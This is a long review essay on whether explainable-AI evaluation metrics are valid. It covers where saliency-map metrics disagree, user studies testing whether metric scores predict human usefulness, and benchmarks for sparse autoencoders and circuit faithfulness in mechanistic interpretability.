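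Localization and faithfulness scores could disagree even if both metrics were perfect. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can predict tumour type in this dataset from parts of the image outside the tumour. A faithful map of such a model should highlight those parts, so it would score badly on localization.

In their position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (July 2026), Elangovan and Ting measured how much heat maps change during the last stage of training. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared the maps from before and after this stage on 2,430 images that all three classified correctly both times. Their main metric takes the pixels above a threshold in each map and divides the number that appear in both maps by the number that appear in at least one. They also report the correlation between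 the two maps. On both metrics, a higher score means the maps changed less.

| Network | LayerCAM, overlap | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, overlap | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

Elangovan and Ting emphasise the difference between the two explanation methods. Measured by overlap, InceptionV3's explanations are the most stable with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201's are the most stable with Grad-CAM++. They conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the method.

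The same results show a sharper conflict between the metrics. With either method, correlation ranks the three networks in the reverse order of overlap. This may be because large maps tend to score high on overlap even when they are unrelated. Two unrelated maps that each mark 80% of an image would have an expected overlap of about 0.67 but a correlation near zero. A claim about stability therefore needs to specify the metric as well as the method.

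### Documenting and testing the metrics

There are far more metrics than any of these studies tested. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed the literature on metrics that need no human participants. They found 362 publications that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Faithfulness had the most metrics, but there was no generally accepted way to measure it. Few metrics of any kind came with a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test the metrics against one another, and leave open the question of when they agree or conflict.

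The 2025 preprint of the review gives two examples of useless explanations that score perfectly on one property. A saliency map that highlights an entire image leaves out nothing relevant, and an explanation that names the same concept for every input is perfectly consistent.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes that every new metric come with a standard information sheet stating which property the metric is meant to measure, what it assumes, when it fails, how a method could game it, and which metrics it may disagree with. This would help with a problem in the two benchmarks, LATEC and DocXEval, which both include effective complexity but compute it differently. In DocXEval, as in the original definition, it depends on how the model responds to altered inputs, and it hardly correlates with the other complexity metrics. In LATEC, it is just the number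 of pixels above a threshold, and it agrees closely with the other complexity metrics.

Gipiškis and Kurasova filled in a sample card for deletion. They warn that deletion is sensitive to the baseline and may disagree with faithfulness correlation when the model responds to missing features in a highly non-linear way. The cat example shows that the two can disagree even when the effects add up. The card template also has no field for whether a high or low score is better. In the sample, they describe a method that games the metric as achieving a high score, but gaming makes the confidence fall quickly, which gives a small area and therefore a low score.

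Documentation can't show that a metric works, so researchers also test the metrics themselves. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a metric's scores stay nearly the same under slight noise and change clearly under severe disruption. A metric that almost always returns 0, as Monotonicity did in DocXEval, would pass the first test and fail the second. Passing both doesn't establish construct validity, because a metric can be steady and responsive but measure something other than what it is meant to measure.

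A stronger test requires a model for which we know the correct attributions. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that without these attributions, metrics usually give only a rough idea of how one method compares with others. In the cat example, the correct map gives the ears 0.5, the eyes 0.4 and the tail 0.1. It scores a perfect 1 on faithfulness correlation. Its deletion score is 0.37, the same as that of Map A, which gives the eyes less than half their true importance, so deletion cannot distinguish the two maps.

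### Why the metrics disagree

Some disagreement is harmless because the metrics measure different properties. An explanation map can match a tumour closely without showing how the classifier reached its output, and it can rank features correctly but get the sizes of their contributions wrong. Researchers can handle these cases by naming the property they tested, as Akter and colleagues recommend.

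Other metrics are bad measures of what they are meant to measure, at least in some settings. The evidence against Monotonicity in DocXEval and the complexity metrics in LATEC is strong because it comes from how the scores behave rather than from whether the metrics agree with one another. Dropping the metrics that disagreed with the majority would have removed Monotonicity but kept the complexity metrics.

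Differences in settings may account for much of the remaining disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between explanation methods is informative only when the methods share a baseline and other settings, and the same reasoning applies to metrics. In LATEC, some faithfulness metrics replaced pixels with black and others with random values, an average colour or a blur. In DocXEval, nearly all the faithfulness metrics used the same baselines, and agreement was stronger. The two benchmarks also differ in their data, models and choice of metrics, so this comparison is only suggestive. Rerunning LATEC with one baseline for every metric would test the idea more directly.

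But agreement on one baseline would not show that the baseline was right. In the cat example, deletion and faithfulness correlation disagree when we black out the parts, but both rank Map B higher when we blur them. Saifullah and colleagues chose the baselines that reduced their models' accuracy least, reasoning that a larger drop probably meant the input looked unnatural. A baseline could also pass this test by leaving much of the information in place, as the blur does with the cat's ears. Blacking out the ears tests what the classifier would do if something hid them, while blurring them tests what it would do if the photograph were out of focus. Comparing more metrics won't show which of these the user needs to know.

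## Do metric scores predict whether explanations help people?

Researchers can find out what users need by giving them explanations and measuring how well the users do. A metric is a useful proxy for such a test only if the explanations that score better also help people more, and few researchers have checked. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI, of which only 5% focused on evaluating the methods in any depth.

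### Choosing the better of two price models

Dinu and colleagues recruited 796 people through Amazon's crowdworking site. Each participant made ten comparisons between two models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. For each comparison, they saw both models' predictions for one listing, how far off the predictions were, and a bar chart of the features that most influenced each model's prediction. They then chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings and counted the New York model as the correct choice because it was more accurate.

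Each participant saw only one kind of explanation: the coefficients of a lasso regression, the coefficients of a ridge regression (a similar linear model), SHAP values for a black-box model, or a placebo chart of random features with random weights. The data had a dense version with 19 numerical features, such as the number of bedrooms, and a sparse version that added eight more features, most of them categories such as the type of room.

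| Correct answers | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP | Random placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On dense data | 55.1% | 54.1% | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| On sparse data | 46.7% | 54.3% | 69.5% | 60.2% |
| Overall | 50.9% | 54.2% | 61.6% | 54.8% |

A random chart contains no information about the models, so people who see one should be right about half the time, but on sparse data they were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown, although the instructions warned against it. This rule gives the right answer in five of the ten dense comparisons and six of the ten sparse ones, which almost exactly matches the results for random charts.

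The ridge group did 13.5 points worse than the placebo group on sparse data. A linear model's coefficients describe exactly what it computes, so any reasonable faithfulness metric would rate them far above the placebo's random numbers. At face value, then, people did better with the explanation that would score far worse.

### Separating the person from the question

To analyse the answers, Dinu and colleagues used item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests and exams. In its simplest form, the model gives each person an ability *α* and each question an easiness *β*:

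P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* + *β*)).

If *α* and *β* add to 0, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and if they add to 1, it is 73%. A person with an ability of 1 therefore has a 50% chance on a question with an easiness of −1. The researchers added terms to this sum for the explanation, the type of data, the number of features in the chart, and each participant's confidence and background. They also added interactions, which let the effect of an explanation depend on the data.

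How well each explanation worked depended heavily on the data. Ridge did best on dense data and worst on sparse data, where SHAP did best. Listings also varied widely in easiness, with a standard deviation of at least 0.59 (the lower end of its 95% interval), which is larger than nearly every other effect in the model. A listing 0.59 easier than average would raise a 50% chance of success to 64%. People differed in ability too, but less than listings differed in easiness.

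Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features in the chart made a difference. The estimated effect was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. This interval is narrow but may still include a large effect, because the charts showed between one and 19 features. If the estimate is the effect of one extra feature, then at the upper end of the interval, going from one feature to 19 would raise a 50% chance of success to 75%.

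### Some groups had easier questions

The change in the ranking of explanations is hard to interpret because participants in different groups compared different pairs of models. On dense data, the New York and Los Angeles models in the ridge group had test accuracies of 0.448 and 0.440, a gap of less than 0.01. In the SHAP group, the accuracies were 0.628 and 0.431, a gap of 0.20. On sparse data, the gap was 0.14 for ridge and 0.36 for SHAP. The better model is presumably easier to identify when the gap is larger, so the 69.5% for SHAP on sparse data may reflect an easier comparison rather than a better explanation.

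Difficulty can't account for everything. On dense data, the SHAP group's gap was about 24 times the ridge group's, but the SHAP group did slightly worse. The ridge group's results also fell as its gap grew. The fairest comparison is between ridge and lasso, because their gaps were almost identical on both kinds of data. The groups' results were one point apart on dense data, but lasso led by 7.6 points on sparse data. Even this lead may come from the errors displayed beside the charts rather than the charts.

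The comparison with the placebo is even less certain, because the appendix that lists the accuracies omits the models used for the random charts. If the accuracy gap between those models was unusually large, the ridge coefficients may not have misled anyone. Researchers could avoid this problem by explaining the same pair of models in every group.

The SHAP result on dense data is the most informative failure because the SHAP group had a substantial difference to find and was right only 52.6% of the time. The ridge and lasso groups had almost no difference to detect. Dinu and colleagues acknowledge that this result is about novices using ranked features to try to pick the more accurate model. Someone who wanted to know why a listing was expensive might have found the same charts useful.

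### Smaller models are easier to predict

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had already tested the number of features in a different way, in four experiments on apartment prices with a total of 3,800 people. Each participant saw a model that used either two or eight features, with its formula either visible or hidden. The rounded predictions were the same in all four groups. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the apartment's actual price.

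People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, and those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even the groups that saw no formula. The number of features is therefore a reasonable proxy for simulatability when people can see a linear model's formula. This doesn't contradict the Airbnb result, because Dinu and colleagues varied how many features the chart displayed, not how many the model used, and asked a different question.

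But being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate on average than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it closely. People who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model (*p* = 0.5).

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the model's formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than participants who didn't (*p* = 0.003), even though the formula showed why it was too high.

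Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten. In a third experiment, participants estimated the prices before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the formula became better at correcting its mistakes. In a fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual apartments. The researchers conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. A score computed from the formula would not reflect the note's effect, because the formula was the same with and without the note.

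### Proxy tasks and real tasks

Many studies only ask participants to predict a model's output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from this proxy task carry over to real decisions. Participants looked at photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgment with either photographs of four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients.

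In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the system's answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the system's answers with both types of explanation, 19 saw the answers alone, and 18 had no help.

| Result | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions in the proxy task | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred in the proxy task | 62% | 38% |
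| Correct decisions when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred in the real task | 37% | 63% |

Participants preferred the photographs of similar plates in the proxy task. In the real task, they preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, even though the lists made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. The proxy task also did not indicate that the photographs would help people notice the system's mistakes.

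The proxy task would not have misled a researcher who cared only about overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation in either task. The 15-point difference on wrong answers also rests on only three mistakes per person for each type of explanation.

Explanations appeared to help in the real task, where participants were right 74% of the time with them and 68% of the time with the system's answers alone (*p* = 0.02). However, Buçinca and colleagues seem to have treated all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. They do report that they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

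They attribute the difference between the tasks to mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the system's answer, but they can ignore it when judging a plate of food. In a small follow-up study that fits this account, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which made them pay attention. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task.

### Changing faithfulness on purpose

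*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested faithfulness more directly by controlling it. The researchers showed 200 people line graphs and asked them how a simulated AI system would classify each one. The system looked for a peak or a valley in one short stretch of the line. Random fluctuations produced many similar peaks and valleys, so participants needed a heat map to tell them where to look. The researchers shifted the heat map so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then classified 20 more without it.

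| Share of the right stretch covered | Average correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

This is the best evidence here that faithfulness matters to people, because the heat maps looked alike in every group and differed only in position. Reducing the overlap from 100% to 70% lowered people's scores by 14.6 points. Reducing it to 55% made no meaningful difference, since people were already close to guessing. A metric could therefore correctly rank a 70% map above a 55% map even though neither helps people much.

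The result for small differences is less clear. Going from 100% to 85% led to an estimated loss of 6.6 points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues think differences of this size are plausible between real explanation methods, so this comparison matters most to someone choosing between them.

Even with a perfect heat map, only 23 of 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right, and 11 of those 23 couldn't correctly describe what the system was detecting. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the system worked, although the group as a whole did little better than chance.

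The experiment measured faithfulness as overlap with a known region, which researchers can't calculate for most real models. It doesn't show that deletion or faithfulness correlation would have detected the same differences. It also used the kind of prediction task that Buçinca and colleagues found unreliable as a guide to real decisions.

### Comparing scores with people's judgments

Other researchers have compared scores on the usual metrics with what people did or thought. Baer and colleagues review three such studies on images. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between metric scores and how well people classified images with an AI system's help. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's ability to predict a model, and on some datasets people predicted worse with the more faithful explanations. Kares and colleagues found that which of three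 methods came out best depended on whether they used metrics, objective tests or participants' ratings. The methods in these studies also differed in how their maps looked, so a faithful but cluttered map may have done worse than a less faithful one that was easier to read.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, studied counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a model to give a different answer. They asked 167 people to rate 85 of these explanations on qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail, and compared the average ratings with seven metrics. Only one metric, the trust score, correlated significantly with overall quality across all the explanations. It checks whether the altered case lies closer to its new class than to any other. Its correlation of 0.31 means it accounted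 for less than 10% of the variation in ratings.

The direction of some correlations depended on the data. Ratings of explanations about poisonous mushrooms correlated negatively with diversity, a measure of how unrelated the changed features are, while ratings of explanations about obesity correlated positively with it. No fixed weight on diversity could therefore improve the prediction of ratings for both. Most statistical models that combined metrics predicted the ratings of new explanations worse than guessing the average.

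These weak correlations may be partly due to the explanations rather than the metrics. All 85 explanations came from one method, and their average ratings were so similar (a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale) that a metric had little variation to predict. Each dataset also had only 25 to 30 explanations, too few to reliably detect correlations below about 0.5.

### Fraud analysts and eight versions of SHAP

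Most of these experiments used laypeople. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, recruited 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 decisions about whether cases such as loans and payments were risky. The researchers compared eight versions of SHAP that replace missing features with different values, such as zero, the average, or values from other cases. Everything else on the screen stayed the same, and some cases had no explanation.

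No version significantly changed the accuracy of decisions, but several made people more confident. With three of them, the odds of a higher confidence rating were about 50% to 60% greater than with no explanation. People who become more confident without becoming more accurate may be less willing to question a mistake.

People gave the highest clarity ratings to a version that ranked near the middle on most metrics. It replaced missing features with values from other cases, drawing each feature separately. The version that replaced missing features with zero had the best deletion score, but its odds of a "clear" rating were 43% below average. The version with the best insertion score was also the most concise by the researchers' sparsity metric, and its odds were 32% below average.

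The explanations may still have been useful. For the version with zeros, the estimated odds of a correct decision were 1.04 times those with no explanation, but the uncertainty was large. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, the results would be compatible with about 68% to 82% with one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared the metrics with clarity and confidence but not with accuracy, so they did not test whether a better score predicts a better decision.

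### Differences between users

If different people do best with different explanations, no metric computed from the explanation alone can predict the results for all of them.

People with different experience prefer different explanations. Stefanowski describes an online survey from Zofia Frackowiak's master's thesis, in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a neural network recognised animals. The survey compared three methods. ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with typical examples, received 1,045 points. ACE, which looks for recurring visual concepts, received 763, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image, received 643. Respondents who had used explanation methods before favoured ProtoPNet more strongly, while newcomers to these methods preferred ACE. Preferences also varied by animal, with ACE winning for the bison and nearly tying for the elephant.

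Respondents tended to choose explanations that highlighted the features they looked for themselves, such as a tiger's stripes. A network may recognise tigers by something else, which is a reason to be wary of preferences. The survey did not test whether the preferred explanations helped anyone predict the network's behaviour or catch its mistakes, and the food experiment shows that people can prefer the less helpful explanation.

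In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested how well 46 people with technical training could predict a model that sorted homes into three price classes, given either LIME or SHAP explanations. The researchers replaced the feature names with codes because participants in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate. Both groups then predicted the model about equally well. When the researchers added counterfactuals and examples of the model's mistakes, predictions improved with both methods, but the LIME group now did better than the SHAP group.

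In the fraud study, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues estimate that professional analysts spent about 12% less time on a typical case than other participants, but found no clear difference in accuracy. With only 37 participants, they could have missed a moderate difference.

### How far have researchers validated the metrics?

Explanations sometimes clearly help people, so the weak links between metric scores and results can't be explained by saying that explanations never help. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to adjust the settings of a virtual egg cooker until it produced a soft-boiled egg. An AI system recommended settings, and some participants were also told which ones were worth changing. This explanation increased their success and reduced their number of attempts, whether it came as a bar chart,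 a list of rules or a sentence. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI system's help, and finds that all three types of explanation improved their decisions.

The egg-cooker explanations told people what to do next, while novices using the Airbnb charts had to work out what a list of important features implied about accuracy. The usual metrics don't measure this difference. A chart can describe a model perfectly and still leave out information the user needs to make a decision.

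Researchers have validated proxies for only a few narrow uses. Laypeople were better at predicting the output of a linear model they could see when it used fewer features, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. A large loss of faithfulness made laypeople worse at predicting a simulated system, but nobody has shown that the smaller differences between leading methods matter. The metrics did not even predict which explanations fraud analysts found clear. None of these experiments involved radiologists or loan officers. It is reasonable to use a faithfulness metric to reject an explanation that points to the wrong part of the input, but a bank choosing between two explanations that score well would still have to test them with its own loan officers.

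## Do methods that study a model's internals have a common measure?

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal computations rather than only its inputs and outputs. Much of it concerns language models, which predict the next word of a text. A network processes its input in layers, and the numbers that each layer produces are its activations. Each kind of method has its own scores, even though researchers can record every activation and change any of them. That access ought to make measurement easier than it is for saliency maps, and a researcher who only wants to know how a network works might hope to check an explanation against the network itself, without user tests.

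### Two tools and their scores

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activation hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to solve this problem by rewriting a layer's activations as a few active features. "Feature" here means a pattern of activation that the autoencoder has learned, not an input such as floor area. For a list of activations *x*, the autoencoder computes

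*z* = *σ*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) and *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂.

The list *z* gives the strength of each feature. There may be tens of thousands of features, but the function *σ* sets most of their strengths to zero. The second step uses the remaining features to rebuild the activations as *x̂*. In the basic version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the strengths in *z*).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second favours sparsity, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers usually report the error together with the average number of active features.

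Neither reconstruction accuracy nor sparsity shows whether the features mean anything. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible list of activations its own feature. It would then rebuild each list perfectly with only one active feature, but the features would explain nothing.

Sparsity can favour worse features. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for mammals and another for pigs, so the word "pig" activates both. If the first changes to "mammals except pigs" and the second also encodes that pigs are mammals, "pig" activates only one feature. The reconstruction is as good as before and the sparsity score improves, but anyone who uses the first feature to detect mammals will miss pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption.

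A circuit is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. A standard example is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with zeros, averages or values from another sentence. They then check whether the network still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

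Let *m* be the network's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The faithfulness of the circuit is

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(network) − *m*(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every component is ablated. Suppose component A adds 3 to *m* when Mary is the right answer and subtracts 3 when John is, while component B adds 1 in both cases. For our sentence, the whole network gives 4. If we ablate with zeros, A by itself gives 3 and nothing gives 0, so a circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 0.75.

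### The same formula for different things

Sparse autoencoders have a score of the same form. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the network predicts text. If the network's prediction loss is normally 2, rises to 10 when they set the activations to zero, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder recovers (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2), or 95%, of the loss.

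A score of 0.95 for both an autoencoder and a circuit would not make them equally good explanations. The autoencoder's score covers one layer on every kind of text, while the circuit's score, its faithfulness, covers one behaviour across the whole network. Both scores are also easy to raise by making the explanation bigger. For example, the complete network, taken as a circuit, has a faithfulness of exactly 1. A fair comparison would have to account for size, but an autoencoder's size is counted in active features and a circuit's in connections, and there is no rule for converting one into the other.

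The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that even circuits differ in their units, since some consist of large modules and others of single neurons or learned features. Researchers who build a circuit from learned features must show that the features reproduce what the network does. Those who build one from modules must work out what each module does. The review also mentions steering vectors, which researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. They judge these vectors by how much the behaviour changes. Researchers can also use autoencoders and circuits to change behaviour, but they usually score those methods in other ways.

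The review proposes evaluating all such methods on five dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the explanation is, whether the identified components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the result. It does not combine these into a total score. Scores can conflict even within a single dimension. If two components can each do a whole job, each scores 1 for sufficiency but 0 for necessity, because removing just one of them changes nothing.

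### Do the usual scores predict usefulness?

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. Some metrics involve tasks people might care about, such as removing knowledge of biology from a model. Another, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender when predicting someone's profession. The researchers delete the autoencoder features most closely linked to gender and measure how far the classifier's accuracy on profession recovers.

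Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve results on the other metrics. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was slightly worse than some others at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction but worsened absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that nobody can meaningfully combine the metrics into one score, because users have different priorities and any weights would be arbitrary.

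Some of the metrics are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored autoencoders repeatedly during training. When the tests deleted 500 features, scores on spurious correlation removal and a related metric, targeted probe perturbation, fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Both are among the five metrics on which Matryoshka did best. Its advantage may be real, since it also led on the other three, but the evidence for it is weaker than if all five metrics were reliable.

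Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, found that the metrics ranked very different autoencoders in broadly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four variants of Matryoshka, the correlation was only 0.08. On many metrics, retraining these variants from different random starting points changed which one ranked first. Researchers usually want to compare small variants like these, so the one that ranks first in a single benchmark run may do so largely by luck.

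*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods for detecting whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and for steering a language model to include the concept in its answers. The tests covered 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 language model. Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

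| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection, 0.5 is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. It beat the autoencoder at both detection and steering. A classifier that only counted words also beat the autoencoder at detection, scoring 0.914. Using labelled examples to choose a better feature greatly improved the autoencoder's detection but not its steering.

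The concepts came from a language model's descriptions of the autoencoder's features, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by matching features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. With these new labels, the autoencoders steered about as well on several forums as LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute and had scored 0.615 in AxBench. Prompting still worked better than either method.

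This shows that the original score measured both the labels and the autoencoder. The comparison with LoRA is less convincing, because the LoRA result comes from the original concepts. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Their result shows how well an autoencoder's best features steer, which is of little help to a user whose concept has no good feature.

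### Circuit scores depend on the metric and the ablation

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one track for circuits and one for finding concepts in activations. Researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes, so the paper split it into two metrics. Both are averages over circuits of many sizes, starting with a thousandth of the network's connections. The performance ratio is the average faithfulness, and higher is better. The model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better.

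The two measures can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit omits components that work against the right answer. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size and another's have 0.9, the first method scores better on performance (1.5 to 0.9), but the second scores better on distance (0.1 to 0.5), where lower is better. The first method is therefore preferable for finding the parts that help a network get the right answer, and the second for reproducing the network's behaviour, including its errors.

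The benchmark's two measures can also favor different methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the language model Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions. A method that selects individual connections did better on distance (0.09, against 0.33 for a method that selects whole components), but the second method did better on the performance ratio (1.87 against 1.00). In that competition, a method that averaged several others did best on performance, and one that discarded connections with inconsistent effects did best on distance. Arad and colleagues found no clear overall winner.

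A single leaderboard entry may combine scores from different sets of circuits. For the sentences about Mary and John, the strongest of the original methods had a performance ratio of 3.20 and a distance of 0.04 on the smaller Gemma 2. If faithfulness averages 3.20, its average gap from 1 must be at least 2.20, not 0.04, so the two scores must describe different circuits produced by the same method.

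Faithfulness also depends on how we ablate. In our example, a circuit containing only component A had a faithfulness of 0.75 when we ablated with zeros. Suppose we instead use counterfactual ablation, which here means replacing activations with those from a sentence in which John is the right answer. Component B still adds 1, so the circuit gives 3 + 1 = 4, the same as the whole network. With everything ablated, A gives −3 and B gives 1, so *m* is −2. The faithfulness is now (4 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 1.

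Both scores are correct. Component B helps make the network prefer "Mary", but it plays no part in switching from one name to the other. The score also depends on the counterfactual sentence. If that sentence contains a random third name, the test measures whether the network can tell "Mary" from an unrelated name. Mueller and colleagues therefore fixed the counterfactual inputs for everyone who uses the benchmark.

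Mueller and colleagues also varied the ablation that one method used while searching for circuits. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the circuits for the Mary and John sentences had a distance of 0.03 when the search used counterfactual ablation, 0.29 when it used averages, and 0.30 when it used constants chosen to do the least damage to the network. However, they scored all the circuits with counterfactual ablation, so the first search used the same ablation as the test. They say they expected it to do best partly for this reason. Their results don't show how it would do if the final test used averages.

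### High scores with little to interpret

The benchmark's second track tests whether researchers can find a given concept in a network's activations. In 17 + 25, for instance, someone using the school method carries a 1. If certain activations store the carried digit, replacing them with those from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that have the predicted effect.

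Sparse autoencoders did no better here than the network's own neurons. In a test that changed a city's continent in the smaller Gemma 2 without changing its country or language, autoencoder features averaged 64% across layers and neurons averaged 66%. A method that learned its features from examples of the concept scored 75%. Every method did poorly on the carried digit. Mueller and colleagues note that the networks may not carry digits at all, so the low scores could be correct findings rather than failures.

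High scores can be just as ambiguous. In the competition, new methods that transform the activations more flexibly raised the score for continents in Llama 3.1 from 75% to about 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible transformation can find almost any concept, including one the network doesn't use, because the transformation can learn to compute the concept itself. They ask for further checks that the network already contained the concept.

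Automated interpretability scores have a similar weakness. A language model is given texts that activate an autoencoder feature, describes what they have in common, and predicts which new texts will activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. According to Chanin, a 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues reported that random features matched those of trained autoencoders on this score, on concept detection and on editing a model's behaviour. Heap and colleagues published *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* in 2025. A randomly initialised network is untrained, so it has no learned mechanism to discover.

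Even in an untrained network, some features are easy to describe because text itself has structure. A feature might respond only to the word "the", for example. An accurate description of when a feature is active therefore doesn't necessarily reveal anything the network has learned. A score for an autoencoder means more if researchers also report the score for random features or an untrained network.

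### Planted mechanisms

The most direct way to check a metric is to build a test model whose mechanism is known in advance. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to complete the Mary and John sentences using a circuit they had chosen. They tested whether each method assigned higher importance to connections inside the circuit than to those outside it. A perfect score is 1, and guessing should score 0.5.

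On the planted circuit, the ranking of ablations reversed. The method that had done best on GPT-2 with counterfactual ablation scored 0.73 with that ablation, 0.77 with the least damaging constants, and 0.78 with averages. These gaps are small and come from one planted circuit, but they support the suspicion that counterfactual ablation did best on GPT-2 because the final test used it too. Exact patching, which ablates every connection in turn and measures the effect, had the lowest distance of all on GPT-2, at 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the planted circuit, below the 0.44 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues had run it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of its poor results. It also tests connections one at a time, which can fail when their effects depend on one another.

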